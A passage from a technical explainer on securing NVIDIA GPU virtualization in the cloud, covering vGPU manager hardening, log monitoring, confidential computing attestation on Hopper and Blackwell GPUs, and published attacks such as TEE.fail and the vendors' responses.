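However, the plugin still needs to send requests to NVIDIA's kernel driver. An attacker could use a flaw in that driver to take over the kernel and remove the restrictions. Linux's rules also don't affect the GSP plugin, which runs on the GPU.

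Writing the rules is difficult because the plugin is closed-source. A provider would have to observe which files and system calls the plugin uses in normal operation, including rare operations such as migration, and repeat this for each release. A mistake could stop customers' GPUs from working. NVIDIA is in a much better position to write these rules, and could also make the plugin run with fewer privileges from the start.

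#### Turning off features

According to NVIDIA, unified memory, debuggers and most profiling tools are off by default on vGPUs. Leaving unified memory off removes a feature that the published GPUBreach attack relied on. Profilers give a guest access to performance counters for the whole GPU, which may include other guests' activity, and let it lock the GPU's clock speed for everyone. Disabling them removes an easy way to spy on other guests. NVIDIA advises enabling profilers for only one guest on each GPU, but its software cannot enforce this.

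An operator can also disable the vGPU's remote console if nobody uses it, which may keep the host from processing picture sizes and memory positions that come from the guest. Disabling live migration would remove more code from a tenant's reach, but the provider could then not empty hosts without interrupting customers. The faster patching that live migration allows is probably worth more than removing that code.

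None of these settings protects the request handlers that every guest needs, and most published flaws in the manager are not known to involve an optional feature.

#### Watching the logs

Logs may reveal failed attacks. On XenServer, NVIDIA labels plugin errors "vmiop_log" in the system log. On VMware's hypervisor, messages from NVIDIA's driver appear in the kernel log, as in an example from Broadcom's support article *Error*. Repeated plugin crashes or malformed requests from one guest deserve investigation, especially if the guest is new.

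Many of these errors are harmless. The XenServer example comes from an outdated guest driver, and Broadcom's from a server setting that was turned off. Mismatched drivers are most likely during an update, so false alarms may be most common while some hosts are still vulnerable. An attacker who succeeds on the first attempt may cause no error at all. An attacker with root access can edit the host's logs, so the host should send them to another machine as it writes them.

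### How confidential computing works with a GPU

With all these measures in place, whoever controls the host can still read the guests on it. Confidential computing is meant to prevent that. The CPU encrypts a guest's memory with a key that the hypervisor never has, and the customer can check what is running before sending it any secrets. Intel's version for virtual machines is TDX, and AMD's current version is SEV-SNP. NVIDIA extended the protection to GPUs with its Hopper generation.

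Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed how this works on an H100, partly by recording the traffic between NVIDIA's driver and the GPU. The process is roughly as follows:

1. The host starts a confidential guest and passes a whole GPU through to it.
2. A security processor on the GPU checks NVIDIA's signature on the GSP's firmware before letting it run.
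3. The driver in the guest and the GSP agree on a shared secret. From this they derive 44 keys for different kinds of traffic.
4. The GPU blocks the host's access to most of its control registers and to a protected region of its memory.
5. The GPU produces an attestation report, which is cryptographic proof of what is running on it. The report contains up to 64 measurements of firmware and settings. The GPU signs it with a key derived from a secret built into the chip.
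6. Software in the guest checks the signature, asks NVIDIA whether it has revoked any of the certificates, and compares the measurements with NVIDIA's reference values. If everything matches, the customer can let the GPU accept work.

The CPU provides a separate attestation for the guest. A cautious customer keeps the key to an encrypted AI model outside the cloud and releases it only after both attestations pass.

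The GPU cannot use ordinary DMA to read the guest's encrypted memory. The driver therefore encrypts data again and puts it in a staging area, called a bounce buffer, that the host can also read. The GPU fetches the data and decrypts it in its protected region. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes a newer method that encrypts the PCIe link in hardware and gives the GPU direct access to the guest's memory. The CPU, the GPU and any switch between them must all support it.

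Data on the GPU must be unencrypted while the processors work on it. On an H100, the memory chips are inside the GPU's package, and the access controls in step 4 keep the host out. To test those controls, Gu and colleagues read the GPU's entire 16-megabyte register space from the host. The share of reads that returned a value other than zero or an error fell from about 8% to 0.02%. That left 1,042 readable fields, whose purpose the researchers asked NVIDIA to explain.

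### A neighbour's guest after the host falls

Suppose Alice escapes from her guest and takes over the host's kernel. Bob has an ordinary guest with a GPU on the same server, and Carol has a confidential guest with a GPU in confidential mode. Carol checked both attestations before loading her model.

| What Alice tries | Bob's guest | Carol's guest |
|---|---|---|
| Read the guest's memory | She sees passwords, keys and data | She sees encrypted data |
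| Record transfers to the GPU | She can read them | The contents are encrypted, but she can see some timing and control information |
| Read GPU memory from the host | Possible | The GPU blocks access to the protected region |
| Read or alter the virtual disk | Possible if the disk is unencrypted | Possible if Carol has not protected the disk herself |
| Stop the guest | Possible | Possible |

Confidential computing would therefore protect Carol from most of the serious effects of an escape. A flaw like CVE-2026-99312, the KVM bug that exposed a DigitalOcean host's memory, should reveal only encrypted data from guests like hers. The design assumes that an attacker may control the hypervisor, so the protection depends little on which bug Alice used.

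It does not protect against denial of service, which NVIDIA excludes from its threat model. It also does not protect against a flaw in Carol's own web server, because anyone who breaks into her guest sees the same unencrypted data that her programs do. Alice could also save Carol's encrypted traffic and try to decrypt it later. NVIDIA (2025) warns of this risk in one multi-GPU mode, where customers must restart the guest to get new keys.

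### Which kinds of sharing it supports

In this example, Carol has a GPU to herself. NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes list only modes that pass through whole GPUs. Several confidential guests can run on one host, each with one Hopper or Blackwell GPU, or a single guest can have eight Hopper GPUs and their switches. NVIDIA's *Platform Support*, which covers an early version for Kata Containers, says that vGPU is not supported.

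In the forum thread *Multi-Tenant Support in NVIDIA Confidential Computing (CC) on a Single GPU*, a user pointed out that NVIDIA's first white paper had included confidential computing for several tenants on one GPU, but the newer one did not. Someone replied that the proposal had used MIG and that the hardware might support it. Customers can't rely on this setup until NVIDIA lists it as a supported mode.

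For now, this protection is not available to the customers most exposed to the Virtual GPU Manager. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* says that this protection keeps models secure even on shared infrastructure. That is reasonable for a shared server, but it could mislead someone who rents part of a GPU. Virtual desktop users would have trouble switching even if they could afford whole GPUs, because the 2025 modes don't let CUDA programs share data with common graphics interfaces such as DirectX and OpenGL.

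Support for linked GPUs has improved. In the Hopper mode with eight GPUs, NVLink traffic is unencrypted, so one guest has to receive all the GPUs and switches. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes encrypted NVLink traffic on Blackwell. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) reports tests on a server with eight B300 GPUs, where a confidential guest can receive one, two, four or all eight. Fabric Manager sets up these partitions from the host before the guest starts. An attacker who controlled Fabric Manager could presumably cut a guest's links, but encryption should stop them from reading the traffic.

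### What the customer still has to trust

With confidential computing, the customer no longer has to trust the hypervisor or the host's NVIDIA software to keep data secret. The customer still has to trust the CPU and its security firmware, the GPU and the firmware on its security processors, and the GSP. NVIDIA's driver inside the guest also handles unencrypted data. Much of this code is closed-source, so Gu and colleagues could not fully check how NVIDIA's CUDA software protects its transfers.

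Attestation proves which firmware a GPU is running, but that firmware may still have flaws. A GPU with an old version could pass if NVIDIA still lists that version as acceptable. When NVIDIA fixes a firmware flaw, customers therefore need to start rejecting the old version, and providers have another component to update. NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* ties each confidential mode to particular versions of the GPU's firmware and driver. It also warns that operators cannot return to some older firmware after an upgrade, so testing beforehand is more important than usual.

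### Published attacks and the vendors' replies

Gu and colleagues found several leaks that an attacker on the host could observe. The GPU and driver encrypt the contents of messages but leave the queue positions and headers readable. By changing the positions, an attacker might be able to repeat, reorder or skip commands. The signals that mark when the GPU has finished erasing memory are also unprotected, so an attacker could tamper with them. The researchers did not recover a customer's model or data this way. They reported the findings to NVIDIA, which does not appear to have responded publicly.

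Attacks on the CPU's part of the system could do more damage, because the guest holds the data before sending it to the GPU. Gu and colleagues cite 12 studies of flaws in AMD's and Intel's technology. In some of the attacks, such as *Heckler* and *WeSee*, a malicious hypervisor sends false interrupts to a confidential guest. Someone who had escaped to the host could try these without physical access to the hardware. CPU firmware updates fix many such flaws, but only if the provider has installed them.

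*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes a different attack, which needs physical access. The researchers built a device for under $1,000 that records traffic between a server's CPU and its memory. The CPU encrypts this traffic, but the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted result. The researchers matched repeated values to recover a key that Intel's attestation system relies on, even though Intel rated the machine as fully up to date.

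With that key, they could sign false reports that TDX was protecting a guest. They also presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own. Applications that checked both attestations accepted an unprotected GPU workload. SecurityWeek quotes the researchers as saying that NVIDIA's system relies on the confidential guest as its trust anchor, so breaking the CPU's attestation also breaks the GPU's.

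In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel says that the research does not change its position that such physical attacks are out of scope. According to SC Media, AMD does not plan a fix either. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel cannot change the memory encryption on existing CPUs with a microcode update. Their summary includes no reply from NVIDIA.

A tenant who escapes remotely cannot attach a device to the server's memory, so the attack does not expose Carol's running guest to Alice. But a stolen key can sign false reports on any CPU. If Alice obtained one, she could start an unprotected guest on the compromised host and persuade a new customer to send it their secrets. Chuang and colleagues suggest that customers accept only CPUs they know are in secure locations, or use a service that verifies where the hardware is. Either check would make a key stolen from someone else's server much less useful.
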